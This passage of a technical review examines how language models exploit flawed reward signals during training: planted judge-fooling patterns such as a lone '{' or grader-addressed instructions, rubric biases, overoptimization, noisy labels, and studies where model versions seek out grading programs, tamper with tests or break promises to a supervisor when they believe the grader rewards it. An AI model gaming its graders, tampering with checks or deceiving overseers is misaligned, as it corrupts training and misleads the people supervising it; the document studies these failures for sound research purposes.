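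These results are compatible with the arithmetic experiments. If a checker rejects English, a model can avoid rejection by answering correctly in another language. Here the rejections depended on whether the question was about a former state, which the model could not change. It could avoid them only by abstaining, which earned half the full reward. False negatives are therefore most harmful when they depend on the question and the model has a safe alternative to answering.

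Even an answer key can cause this problem. On one dataset, simple text matching rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, spread over all kinds of questions. Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions and ended up performing slightly worse than the untrained model. In four of six Qwen runs, the model answered "I don't know" to everything, and this time training also damaged its ability to answer. When forced to answer, these models were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% before training.

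False positives for individual answers generalize much less. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted. By contrast, training with a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Both false positives and false negatives can therefore generalize if they follow a pattern that the model can recognize in the question or reproduce in its response.

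Average results can hide the loss of a whole category. Models trained with a strict judge refused about as many questions they knew the answers to as models trained with equally frequent random rejections, but they refused different questions. Finding the problem requires counting refusals separately for each kind of question. It is uncertain how far the result extends, because the main experiments covered only short factual questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A test on a different refusal task could not show whether such gaps spread there too, because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

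## Which biases does a policy find, and how soon?

A policy usually finds the flaw that is already earning it the most undeserved reward when training starts. That amount depends on both how often the policy produces the trigger and how often the judge accepts it. A judge can therefore have a serious flaw that the policy never exploits and a milder one that takes over within 50 steps. This rule works for triggers that a policy produces by chance, but it may fail for models that reason about how they are graded.

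### Exposure

Training can reinforce a response only if the policy writes it and the judge rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in one number, the exposure of a pattern. Let p̂ be the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern (its propensity), and FPR the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. With N responses per training step, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step is

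$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,\text{FPR}$$

Each step used 32 prompts with eight responses each, so N = 256. In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's responses merely claimed that an advanced algorithm had shown the answer to be correct. The judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewards per step. Another 0.59% of responses promised a proof but gave none. The judge accepted that promise on 90% of problems, but its exposure was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4. The policy exploited the claim about the algorithm first, at step 60, although in an audit of the judge alone, the promised proof would have ranked as the greater danger.

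### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems for 300 GRPO steps, with a language model judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 patterns known to fool judges, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and instructions addressed to the grader.

Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses contained one of these patterns, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepts them all. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated across three versions of the policy. Because the doses did not depend on the judges' error rates, the experiment could separate the effect of propensity from that of the false positive rate.

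The 36 main runs covered seven judges and included three controls without planted patterns. Every ten steps, the researchers measured the share of the policy's answers that showed a pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted a pattern as exploited once this share had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive measurements.

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of false positive rate and propensity. That pattern also had the highest false positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two, but in five runs it had neither. The policy exploited no patterns in the control runs.

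The false positive rate alone separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one.) Exposure improves most on the false positive rate when predicting which flaw the policy finds first. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.379. For example, a judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while one with 93.3% accuracy accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run.

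The planted patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal training. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests, each with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from one of its two factors, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

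| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Exposure | Exploited at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim about an algorithm | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| | Promised proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Promised proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | – |

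In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

### Why half the exposure means twice the wait

In the main runs, exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure. The fitted exponent was −1.03, where exact inverse proportion would give −1. Each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards before that step.

The law of motion that Rad and colleagues derived for random noise suggests why. If p is now the share of responses with the trigger, the factor p²(1 − p)² in that law is nearly p² while the trigger is rare. With α again for the learning rate and g for the gap in expected advantage between these responses and the rest,

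$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha\, g\, p^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{1}{\alpha g}\left(\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p}\right)$$

Once the trigger is several times more common than at the start, 1/p is small compared with 1/p₀, and the wait is about 1/(α g p₀). Halving the starting share p₀ therefore doubles the wait. Most of the wait passes while the trigger is still rare, because rewards make the trigger more common, which brings in more rewards.

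The formula predicted that exploitation in the first run in the table would begin at step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. It began at step 60. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

If the formula held at an exposure of 0.03, the unmodified policy would need more than 10,000 steps to exploit any of the 14 patterns. That is a long extrapolation, and other policies have been much quicker. Li and colleagues' collapsed runs on MATH took only about 170 steps, without any planted examples. Luck also matters at this exposure, because a rewarded example turns up only about once in 33 steps. This may be why only some of Li and colleagues' runs collapsed.

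Ordinary training data can also accidentally make a model more likely to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

### Exploitation only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues ran each of four judges on both hard and easy problems. The untrained policy had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems. On the easy ones, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread.

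The difference arises because GRPO compares responses within a group, so a reward produces a larger advantage when few other responses in the group receive one. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. Each successful exploit therefore received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

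For training to reinforce a pattern, its average reward must also exceed the group's average. If the judge accepts 64% of all responses to a problem, a pattern that it accepts 61% of the time scores slightly below average, so training makes it rarer. On a hard problem with 21% acceptance, the same pattern scores far above average. Replacing the false positive rate in the exposure formula with the difference between that rate and the average acceptance rate, and scaling by the standard deviation of the rewards, raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference in advantages, although the difference remained when the researchers looked at a single source.

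Once an exploited pattern fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the policy exploited "{" first but had switched to "Thought process:" by the end. Exposure at the start therefore predicts which flaw the policy exploits first, while the false positive rate matters more for later ones, provided the policy still produces them.

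Fixing one flaw in a reward signal may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

These results come from one small policy. The method covers only a list of known patterns, so it cannot rank a flaw that nobody has thought to look for.

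### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reversed this design. They left the policy alone and put the bias in the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B using a larger model as the judge to score responses against a rubric. A separate judge looked for one feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the score of any response that had it. The score before this addition served as the true reward.

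The experiments tested four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. Hacking began when two signs appeared together: the biased score diverged from the original one, and the feature became common among high-scoring responses. The odds ratio in the table compares a feature's odds of appearing in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses.

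| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A certain format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | A certain format | – | Never |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | – | Never |

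Features that accompanied good responses spread sooner, as did the phrases with a positive conditional advantage in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task. When a feature appears mostly in poor responses, its bonus must outweigh their lower scores before the feature is reinforced. The pattern has exceptions, and six runs are too few to separate this effect from that of how common each feature was at the start. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy never exploited the last two biases because it rarely produced the features in those tasks. This fits the idea of exposure, since a blessing is a natural end to a message about someone's health but an odd addition to most other responses.

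Once a policy discovers a bias, how fast the bias spreads depends on how easily the policy can produce the feature. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. In training, the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

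Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. On a benchmark of health questions, the model trained with this bias scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 42.8 before any training.

### Does a stronger judge hold out longer?

A fluent solution with ordinary mistakes may be enough to fool a judge that has no answer key, even without a special trigger. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems. The judges saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer.

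A policy can encounter such a flaw from the first step. The smaller policy got about 76% of its early training answers wrong, and a judge with 3 billion parameters initially accepted 26.5% of wrong answers. With 64 responses per step, the judge would wrongly accept about 13 of them, far more than for any pattern in the table of planted pairs.

Wang measured how much of the available room for error each policy used. For example, if a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the policy has used half of the remaining 80 points. The table gives results for the smaller policy. The AUC is the chance that the judge, at the start, scores a right answer above a wrong one.

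| Judge | AUC | Steps until half the room is used | Share used in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 192 (estimate) | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 25 | 0.85 |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, policies took longer to exploit larger judges and exploited them less deeply by the end. Size was a poor predictor across families, as the three largest judges show. Over all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the final depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC. The correlation between AUC and the speed of exploitation was weaker and could be due to chance.

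Two of Wang's comparisons contradict some researchers' expectation that a judge's lead over the policy matters more than the judge's own ability. In one, the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but it was half fooled 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations, however, Wang could not formally separate the effects of lead and ability.

The policies' accuracy improved little as they learned to exploit the judge. Under the 3B judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Rewards based on the correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller policy no detectable gain, so the judges don't fully explain the smaller policy's lack of progress.

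### Biases that stay inert

Frequent false rewards do not always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward but hardly changed accuracy elsewhere. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set of about 105 per task, with five random seeds for each.

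About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the larger set of tests, although a detailed audit found that only about half of these were actually wrong. The failure rate was high from the start but did not grow, and the upper confidence bound on the loss of accuracy elsewhere was only 0.75 points.

The errors had no common trigger for the policy to learn. Each flaw affected only one task, so a wrong program that passed there earned no reward on other tasks. Even on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Correct programs earned the same reward as wrong ones, so within a group that contained both, training did not reinforce the wrong programs more than the correct ones. For most of the persistent flaws, programs with the same wrong outputs made up at least as large a share of the model's accepted programs before training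 as they did later.

Exposure is therefore a good guide only if the rewarded responses share something the policy can repeat on other prompts. An audit can still show where false rewards will occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training, and the share wrongly accepted had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards during training.

Some triggers apply to every prompt but are hard to hit. For example, a policy has less control over the exact length of a solution than over whether it includes a particular word. In an appendix, Egashira and colleagues describe a verifier that accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. In most settings the false positive rate stayed below 30%, and the verifier's errors only delayed training. Wide ranges were easier to exploit, as were ranges near 300 tokens, about the length the model's responses reach under a perfect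 verifier.

### Models that reason about their grader

All of these predictions assume that a policy finds a trigger by chance and then repeats it. A model that detects it is being graded could instead infer what the grader rewards and produce a feature it had almost never used before.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on such beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and the model's users preferred double ones. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never showed a model following either preference, so any difference in the code came from what each copy believed.

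The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Later stages followed the grader's supposed preferences more strongly. When the documents set users against company leaders or European law, the differences changed little across stages, so a better ability to absorb documents does not fully explain the trend.

Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks and the company's leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

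Training that rewards cheating also strengthened the tendency to adopt the grader's preferred coding style. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with its tests shifted toward that style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

Such a model's propensity to produce a pattern depends on its beliefs, and can jump before the pattern has earned any reward. Sampling the starting policy could then badly underestimate the exposure. But Højmark and colleagues gave the model its beliefs, so their experiment does not show that models can correctly guess a real judge's flaws. They also studied only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks.

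Models sometimes look for information about how they are graded. In tests designed to bring out the behavior, versions of o3 searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of samples. Models could also easily guess that a judge prefers length or a confident tone, but few would deduce that it accepts a lone "{". Chance probably still explains the discovery of strange flaws better than that of predictable ones. For predictable flaws, developers could sample the policy's usual responses and also measure how often it complies when told what the judge favors.

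## When does random noise turn into a lasting error?

Random noise turns into a lasting error when the same random errors stay in the reward throughout optimization. This happens, for example, when developers fit a reward model once to human choices and then optimize a policy against it for thousands of steps. The policy shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates by chance. This may only exaggerate the improvement, or it may reverse it, depending on how extreme the errors can be and whether they are related to quality.

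### The best of 1,000 responses

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to a prompt. Their true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores each response as its true quality plus an error, which has the same distribution and is unrelated to quality. Scoring a response again gives the same error. The developer keeps the response with the highest score.

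The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 4.6. For independent bell-curve variables, the expected quality q of a response with score s and error e is

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,s = \frac{s}{2}$$

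The winner's true quality is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of its score are noise. The errors average zero over all 1,000 responses but are positive on average among winners. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the formula above and calls the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

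Averaging fresh ratings reduces the effect. With four independent ratings per response, the variance of the error falls to 1/4.

| Independent ratings per response | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| No error | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With one rating per response, a single choice gives the same result whether the errors are fresh or frozen, but the results differ once training repeats the choice. Fresh errors largely cancel, and the policy moves toward the truly best response, which has a quality of 3.2. Frozen errors make the same response win every time, so the policy settles at a quality of 2.3 however long training lasts.

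More search widens the gap between score and quality. The best of 10 responses scores 2.2 and has a quality of 1.1, so luck contributes 1.1 points instead of 2.3. But true quality also rises with more search, so under these assumptions frozen noise makes optimization wasteful but not harmful.

### Reused test questions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the same effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. The loop reused this set in every round, so the random error from the choice of questions stayed the same. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on another 600 questions.

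At the end, the loop's own score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. With 16 questions, the measured gain for versions accepted in the first round averaged 9.1 points too high. A bell-curve model of the noise predicted an average of 9.0 but was off by several points on individual tasks.

Luck can also block later progress. If a version happens to suit the 16 questions, its score is inflated, and a truly better version may fail to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as a cause.

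### When more search makes the result worse

Errors that follow a bell curve are rarely extreme. If extreme errors are more common, a very high score stops being evidence of quality. For example, suppose half of all responses are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. To reach a score of s, a good response needs an error of s − 1 and a bad one an error of s. The odds that the response is good are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the error. The table shows the probability that a response with a given score is good.

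| Distribution of the error | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (standard deviation 1) | 98.9% | 99.99% | Nearly 100% |
| Exponential tails (p falls as e^(−x)) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power-law tails (p falls as 1/x⁴) | 71% | 60% | 51% |

If the error follows a bell curve, the extra point of error that a bad response needs to match a good one becomes less likely as scores rise. With power-law tails, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so the highest scores reveal almost nothing about quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that three patterns hold generally when quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of it: as best-of-n selection draws more responses, quality approaches its maximum, levels off below it, or eventually falls back to the average of a random response.

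Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. If error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

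If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no more true quality than the starting policy. Such a policy leaves nearly all its responses unchanged and occasionally produces one with an enormous error. Say that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000, and a new policy produces such responses 1% of the time. The average reward rises by about 10 or more, while the divergence is only

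$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\,\ln 0.99 \approx 0.15$$

If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 requires a divergence of 10²/2 = 50. The penalty can therefore stop the policy from exploiting bell-curve errors but not heavy-tailed ones. The theorem shows only that these policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that training won't necessarily find them. A reward with an upper limit also rules them out.

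### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses by a chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings did too. The researchers also ran an automated search for strings with extreme scores. The highest-scoring string it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35. Doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

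These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the researchers measured the distribution of scores rather than errors and could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

The more doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think probably fails in practice. It can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, because their spread can still differ. In the example with good and bad responses, suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. A response that scores 2 then has a 67% chance of being good, but one that scores 5 has only a 1.5% chance. Extreme scores come mostly from the bad responses because their errors vary more.

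Gui and colleagues prove that selection can then do worse than picking at random, and simulations confirmed this. In one failing case, the scores still ranked responses correctly 83% of the time. This error counts as random noise because it depends only on the true reward. It would average out if it were redrawn for each scoring, but when it stays fixed, more search can make the results worse.

Gui and colleagues found few such failures on real responses. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, using pools of 32 responses per prompt, and all the failures were in code generation. But pools this small can miss failures that appear under stronger optimization. An error confined to the top 0.1% of responses hardly affects selection until the search covers about a thousand responses, and reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy than best-of-32 selection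 does.

### The first measurements of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how true reward changes as optimization against a reward model continues. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimized a policy against each one.

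At first the gold reward rose with the smaller model's score, but then it fell while that score kept rising. They call this overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more data gave higher peaks. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier.

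Independent bell-curve noise, as in the example of 1,000 responses, lowers α and leaves β near zero. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so d is 1.2 for the best of 10 and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. True quality rises by 1.1 and 2.3, or about 0.9 per unit of d in both cases. Without the noise, it would rise by 1.3 per unit.

Noise in the labels cannot explain the fall in gold reward, because the gold model's choices contained none. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labeled responses, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the fall to errors that depend on quality, although they don't rule out heavy tails in the reward models that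 Gao and colleagues used.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traced overoptimization mainly to reward errors on the highest-quality responses. A reward model that ranks these responses correctly can guide training well even if it is inaccurate elsewhere.

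Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached. This peak increased linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, and √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. In their theory, growth is slow because comparisons provide information only about the responses they include, and the quality of the best of those responses grows about as slowly. The theory also implies that developers should let the policy's KL divergence grow only in proportion to ln M, because a larger divergence risks overoptimization.

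Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with noisy labels, drawn once and then kept fixed. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but √(ln M) still described the peak well, if slightly less closely. A large enough dataset therefore averages out much of the noise, and what remains becomes a fixed error in the reward model. The fit concerns only the shape of the curve, so it doesn't show that the noise did no harm.

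### How noisy labels mislead a reward model

Fitting a reward model turns chance errors in individual labels into a systematic preference for some feature. Consider a simple linear reward model that includes a feature unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. If the model learns from 10,000 ratings with errors of standard deviation 1, it will typically give this feature a weight of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, positive or negative by chance. A test on similar data would hardly reveal the mistake, because it typically changes a score by only 0.01. But the error grows with the feature, so if the weight is positive, a policy that raises the feature to 500 gains five undeserved points.

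In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed failures of this kind in simulated robots. One robot arm was trained to reach for a target. Its reward model predicted preferences with 96.6% accuracy but gave joint speed a slightly positive weight. The arm spun very fast and reached the target in 10% of trials, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The preferences were noise-free, and the weight came from a weak correlation in the training data, but noisy labels can add more such weights.

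The researchers then made the simulated rater choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Test accuracy stayed high, but the trained robots performed much worse. For a robot that feeds a patient, they compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. A distance of zero means the two functions are equivalent.

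| Preferences used for learning | Distance on the learning data | Distance on data reached by optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

On the learning data, the reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from noise-free preferences, but it was further away in the situations that the robot reached through optimization. The fit on the learning data may have been better because raters make more mistakes on close pairs, so noisy choices carry information about the size of a difference, whereas noise-free choices show only which option is better.

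In one set of runs, noise that changed fewer than 3% of the labels was enough to cause a lasting error, and adding more data with the same share of mistakes seemed to make matters worse. This conflicts with the idea that more data averages out noise, and with the language model results of Aouad and colleagues. The irrelevant features available to the robots' reward models may explain the difference, since Tien and colleagues found that noise and irrelevant features together did more damage than either alone. The distances come from one task and three random seeds.

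Even without noisy labels, a model's accuracy on existing data can poorly predict the result of optimizing against it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an accurate and calibrated model, fitted to randomized data, recommends an option that has none of the predicted benefit. This happens because optimization selects an option from a region with little data, where the model's errors are largest.

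### Labels that depend on the policy

In all these cases, the labels describe the response itself, but some automatic labels also depend on what a model does afterwards. A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Since human labels for every step are expensive, developers often label a step by having a language model finish the solution several times from that point. Under a common rule, the step counts as correct if at least one of these continuations reaches the right answer.

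*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors in these labels. A wrong step gets a good label if the model later repairs the mistake, and a correct step gets a bad label if the model later fails. With eight continuations, a wrong step that the model repairs 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% chance of a good label. A correct step from which the model succeeds only 10% of the time has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of a bad label.

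Sampling more continuations does not solve the problem. With 50, both the correct step and the wrong one almost always get a good label. Developers could instead use the share of successful continuations as the label. More samples would reduce its scatter, but it would settle at 20% for the wrong step and 10% for the correct one, so the wrong step would still rank higher. The share measures how often this model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. If developers relabel with the policy as it improves, the errors change too, because a policy that gets better at correcting itself makes more wrong steps look right.

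Xie and colleagues compared such labels with human ones. Between 61% and 67% of the labels were correct, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations, and larger models did not produce better labels. The researchers then had a language model check whether each successful continuation had repaired the step in question, and if it had, they counted it as a failure. This raised accuracy to between 67% and 71%.

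They also trained process reward models on the labels and used the models to choose the best of eight solutions to each math problem. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen answers on four benchmarks.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer, always taking the most probable next word | 72.7% |
| Reward model trained on the original labels | 71.5% |
| Reward model trained after the check for repairs | 74.7% |
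| The same, after further rounds of label correction | 75.9% |
| Most common of the eight answers | 75.8% |

The reward model trained on the original labels chose worse answers than the policy gave without any selection. The full correction fixed this, but it only matched a majority vote, which needs no reward model. The further rounds replaced labels with the reward model's own scores where the two strongly disagreed. This helped here, but it could entrench the model's mistakes, much as training on a model's own wrong answers does.

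### Turning frozen errors back into fresh ones

Several remedies bring in new information, with new errors, to replace or outweigh a frozen error:

- Rating the winner again with an independent source. In the example of 1,000 responses, new ratings of the winner would average 2.3 instead of 4.6. Hu and Tang tested the first and current versions of the instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average exaggeration of the gain, though single estimates were still off by about six points.
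- Drawing new test questions for every round. Lucky questions then can't favor the same version twice. In a small trial by Hu and Tang, with three runs on one task, this did not improve the final result.
- Collecting new preferences on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. This gives the reward model data from the region that the policy has reached, so it can correct the errors that the policy is exploiting.
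- Training several reward models on separately collected labels, which averages out only the errors they do not share.

Retraining has the most evidence behind it. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning predicts a final gold reward of

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

The extra reward, βd ln k, comes entirely from reducing the β term. Retraining does not change the α term, so the ordinary optimizer's curse recurs in each round with new chance errors.

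Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining with a small language model and a larger gold reward model. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Combining the preferences from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round, probably because it also averages over more labels.

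*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. The paper proposes using the policy's internal states to update the reward model during training, so that the reward model is not a fixed target. But unlike new human preferences, those states contain no independent judgment of whether an apology was good.

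Smith and Winkler propose a statistical correction that needs no new ratings. It shrinks each estimate toward the average, with noisier estimates shrunk more. In the example, this halves every score, so the winner's falls from an inflated 4.6 to 2.3. The same response still wins, because the correction changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others or some responses were expected to be better before they were rated.

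## How can preference learning be made robust to noisy labels?

If raters pick the wrong response at random and at a known rate, developers can change the training loss so that the mistakes cancel on average, though this takes more data. The same change does not remove a bias that raters share, and can strengthen it. Such a bias can't be detected from the labels alone, because they would look the same if raters really had that preference.

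### Flipped and biased comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap Δ between two responses' scores into the probability σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) that a rater prefers the first. (In this section, σ stands for this function and not for a standard deviation.) Suppose each label has a chance ε of naming the wrong response. The first response then wins with probability

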